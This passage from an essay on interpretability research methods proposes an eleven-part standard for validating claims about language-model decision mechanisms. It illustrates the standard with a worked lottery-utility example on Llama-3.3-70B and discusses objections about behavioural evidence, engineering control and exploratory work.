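Each method has assumptions that its usual score does not test, so the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts. The first three columns of the table follow Lin and Liu, and the last adds a possible test.

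| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumptions | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patch effect | The patch opens no dormant route; the listed components carry the whole effect; the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest | Patch without the direction's disconnected component; ablate components in groups |
| SAE steering | Change in behaviour when a feature is strengthened | The features are the model's own units and not one decomposition among many; no feature splits into simpler ones | Repeat with SAEs of other sizes and seeds |
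| Causal abstraction | IIA | The match between procedure and network holds under intervention; the search found this match and did not create it | Run the same search on a network with random weights; test on new material |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after ablation | The information is in the ablated part; ablation removes all of it | Train a new probe after ablation and see whether it can still read the information |

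### A precedent from medical devices

Regulators already accept evidence from some computational models. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on simulations, such as a calculation of the stress on an implant, in applications for medical devices. The guidance builds on a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. A company states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The agency calls this role the context of use. The evidence the company needs depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

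Research with language models could adopt this approach, requiring less evidence for a simulation that helps a psychologist choose which lotteries to test on people than for one that replaces a survey in setting policy. The technical checks transfer less well, because engineers can compare a stress simulation with known physical equations, but nobody has a specification of how a trained network should weigh a lottery. The guidance covers models built from physical or other known principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning.

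### A proposed standard

The following standard combines these proposals with controls from the experiments described earlier. The combination is new, so nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numerical thresholds that follow are suggestions. A researcher who validates a claim about a decision pathway should:

1. State the claim in one sentence, say whether it is causal, and name the model, tasks and prompts it covers.
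2. Fix the model version and keep it available, with its settings and numerical precision.
3. Show that the behaviour is reliable across runs and wordings before explaining it.
4. Register the proposed mechanism in advance, together with at least one rival that fits the known results and a test on which the two disagree.
5. Run the whole analysis on a null model.
6. Intervene on the mechanism, and report the size of the effect with its uncertainty and the effects of matched control interventions.
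7. Check choices that the intervention should leave alone, and look for other routes to the same answer.
8. Repeat the tests on prompts that played no part in finding the mechanism.
9. Have an independent team repeat the analysis.
10. Collect human data that could contradict the claim, if the claim is about people.
11. List the changes to the model or its use that would require a new validation.

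A purely descriptive claim needs only the first three parts, new wordings, replication and the conditions for revalidation. Calibrated estimates of what a population would answer also need human data, but they don't need an account of the mechanism.

Naming a rival explanation in advance does more than the other parts of the standard to prevent a false conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report which alternatives remain unresolved, and warns that they can make a favoured explanation win by considering only a few candidates. Naming a rival in advance doesn't remove that risk, but it lets readers see whether the researcher chose a strong one.

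The rival also provides a way to set the reliability threshold. For a single model, the switch point has to be measured precisely enough to tell the claim from its rival. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. If the claim and its rival predict similar switch points, a severe test requires measuring them with many wordings.

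Held-out prompts should differ in more than their numbers. Lin cites a test of false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. Changing one part of a prompt can also alter what the model assumes about the rest. A model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may infer that competitors' prices have risen too. A larger safe amount might suggest a game with higher stakes, so some of the lottery prompts should state the range of prizes.

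To replicate a finding, another team should start from the archived weights and look for the mechanism without being told where it is, because rerunning the original script would reproduce its mistakes. Claims about language models in general also need evidence from several models. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five independent models as descriptions of those models only.

### What researchers can meet now

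| Claim | Evidence required | Can researchers meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs a research task accurately | Agreement with known answers; stability under rewording | Yes, with any model |
| The model responds in a certain way under stated conditions | A fixed version; reliability; new wordings | Yes, but with closed models only while the version remains available |
| A population would give a certain answer | Human answers from a random subsample | Yes, with any model |
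| People would respond in a certain way to a question nobody has asked them | Accuracy on a random sample from a defined set of tasks | Only for questions within that set |
| An internal representation contributes to a choice | Interventions with controls; null models; new prompts; replication | On open-weight models, for narrow tasks |
| The model decides by a particular procedure | The same, plus tests that exclude rival procedures | Only in small or purpose-built networks |
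| People decide by the procedure found in the model | The same, plus experiments on people | Not yet |

The last column is a judgment about the evidence so far. Small networks have an advantage because researchers can check every rival explanation in them, or build in the procedure themselves and so know the right answer.

### The lottery claim under this standard

Suppose a researcher wants to validate this claim: "For lotteries of up to 500 tokens, this copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives each amount a value that rises less than proportionally with the amount, and picks the option with the higher average value." The values follow the curved utility with an exponent *a* of about 0.76.

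The fixed cut-off and the two-and-a-half-times rule are easy rivals, because a 25% chance of winning separates both from the curved utility. A harder one is a model that values tokens in exact proportion to their number but treats chances as smaller than they are. For a lottery with probability *p* of winning *n* tokens, the curved utility switches where

*p* × *n*^*a* = *s*^*a*,

with *s* as the safe amount. Raising both sides to the power 1/*a* gives

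*p*^(1/*a*) × *n* = *s*.

A model with no curvature has this switch point if it treats a probability *p* as *p*^1.32, so that a 50% chance counts as 0.40 and a 25% chance as 0.16. The two procedures agree on every lottery with a single prize, so a switch at 312.5 tokens for the 25% lottery would refute the easy rivals but couldn't distinguish between these two.

A lottery with two prizes can distinguish the curved utility from its rival. Suppose the model chooses between a certain amount and a lottery with a 50% chance of 400 tokens and a 50% chance of 100. Under the curved utility, the model prefers the lottery until the certain amount reaches about 238 tokens. The rival gives the larger prize a weight of 0.40 and the smaller one 0.60, so under it the model switches at 0.40 × 400 + 0.60 × 100 = 220. The researcher can register the midpoint, 229, as the dividing line.

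If the switch point varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 40 tokens, the average over 20 wordings has a standard error of about 9. A model that followed the rival would then average above 229 about 16% of the time. With 80 wordings, the standard error is about 4.5 and the chance falls to about 2%, which makes the test reasonably severe.

| Part of the standard | What the researcher registers | Result that makes the claim fail |
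|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 80 wordings, with the lottery as option A in half of them | The switch point varies too much to separate 220 from 238 |
| Rival procedures | Switches near 312.5 for the 25% lottery and near 238 for the two-prize lottery | A switch nearer 125 in the first case or below 229 in the second |
| Null model | The same search for the values of the options in 20 copies with random weights | Any random copy scores as high as the real network |
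| Intervention | Swapping an option's value between two-prize lotteries changes the choice as predicted | The choice follows the rival's prediction, or a control swap has at least half the effect |
| Side effects | Changing the curvature leaves the choice between a certain 60 and a certain 50 alone | The model starts to take the 50 |
| Other routes | Ablating the proposed components together with likely backups makes choices less sensitive to the amounts | Sensitivity stays the same |
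| New prompts | Other amounts, "coins" for "tokens", answers in words | The predicted effects disappear |
| Replication | A second team searches the same weights | It finds an equally good mechanism that predicts a different two-prize switch |

The researcher has to run the swaps on two-prize lotteries because the rival accounts make the same prediction for every swap between single-prize lotteries. The side-effect test works because 60 tokens are worth more than 50 under any positive exponent, so an intervention that makes the model choose 50 tokens over 60 has changed something other than curvature.

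A failure on one row doesn't always refute the whole claim. If the swaps fail but the behaviour fits, the model may still compute a curved utility in a form the search missed, but the researcher can report only the pattern of choices. A switch below 229 in the two-prize lottery is more serious, because it means the procedure predicts the wrong choices, and no further work on the network's internals can fix that.

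Fan and colleagues' published results fall far short of this standard because their lottery prompts varied only the prize and they reported no ablation. The claim has to specify "this copy" because their second copy of the model, run with different settings, switched at about 100. A change of precision or answer format should therefore require a new validation, as should any change to the weights or system prompt.

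To extend the claim to people, the researcher would also offer them the two-prize lottery. If they switched near 220, that would count against the curved utility as an account of their choices, even if the network had passed all its tests.

### Is behaviour the right level?

Friedman and Duede object to studies that start by searching inside the model for a state and call it a belief, desire or intention if it meets a list of conditions. A belief, for example, should usually be accurate, fit with other beliefs, apply across topics and guide behaviour. But a lawyer can proceed as though a client were innocent without believing it, an attitude the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, and acceptance can meet much the same conditions. The main difference is that acceptance changes with the practical stakes, and a probe trained on true and false sentences does not test for such changes.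 To tell the two apart, researchers have to observe the model in many situations.

They compare this to neuroscience, where researchers studying how weakly electric fish respond to signals first applied the signals to the whole fish. When the researchers watched fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. They found the mechanism that filters prey signals only after that.

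Friedman and Duede are right about the order of work, and the lottery example supports their view. The two-prize question separates curved utility from the alternative hardest to distinguish from it better than any amount of patching on single-prize lotteries. Behavioural evidence is also enough for many practical questions, such as whether a model's choices change after a long conversation.

Their argument doesn't make internal tests unnecessary, though. The fish study ended with the discovery of a mechanism, and they accept that mechanistic work is worth pursuing. They also acknowledge that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, which is a serious limit when the claim is about the process itself. Two procedures can agree on every question a researcher has thought to ask and still differ on others. Finding a mechanism inside the network can help the researcher decide what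 to ask next. For example, finding a cut-off stored at 125 would suggest a test in which the safe amount is changed.

### Is useful control enough?

Some researchers treat interpretability as engineering. If they can set the switch point wherever they like, they may not care what the steering direction represents. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that other researchers can describe their results without it. But a steering experiment does establish a cause, and researchers should be able to say so. The rule would also miss a paper that avoids causal language but implies that the model ordinarily uses the direction, just by calling it a "risk-aversion vector".

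An engineering claim also needs a standard, though a shorter one. The developer should show that the control works on new prompts, outperforms a simple prompt or a baseline direction, and leaves other abilities intact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty. Fan and colleagues' probe is plausibly a useful control, but it doesn't explain why the model was cautious to begin with.

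### Would strict rules stop exploration?

Researchers often find mechanisms by trying many things, and few would try if every attempt needed a registered rival explanation and a second team. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore exempts work that generates hypotheses. Lin's workflow lets researchers register one plan for developing the instrument and a later one for the main experiment. Lin accepts that the process will slow publication but considers it worth the delay.

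Some tests need fewer resources than others. Researchers can shuffle the labels or randomise part of a network without retraining the language model, and they can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. Barez and colleagues warn that scoring a method on all five of their dimensions could be prohibitively expensive in large studies, mostly because of the repeated runs and the human participants. A small laboratory could reasonably run the less demanding tests itself and leave replication to others.

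Authors could also meet the rules with boilerplate. Lin and Liu recognise this risk and want reviewers to look for real assumptions and tests, not just a completed form. A requirement to name a specific result that would make the claim fail is harder to meet with stock phrases, because a reader can check whether that result was ever likely.

Researchers doing exploratory work need only label it as exploratory, in both the abstract and the methods, and record what they tried. A team that searched 80 layers and several hundred features before finding a direction that moves the switch point can publish that direction as a candidate, along with those numbers. Another team can then test that one direction on new lotteries, with a small fraction of the work the search took.
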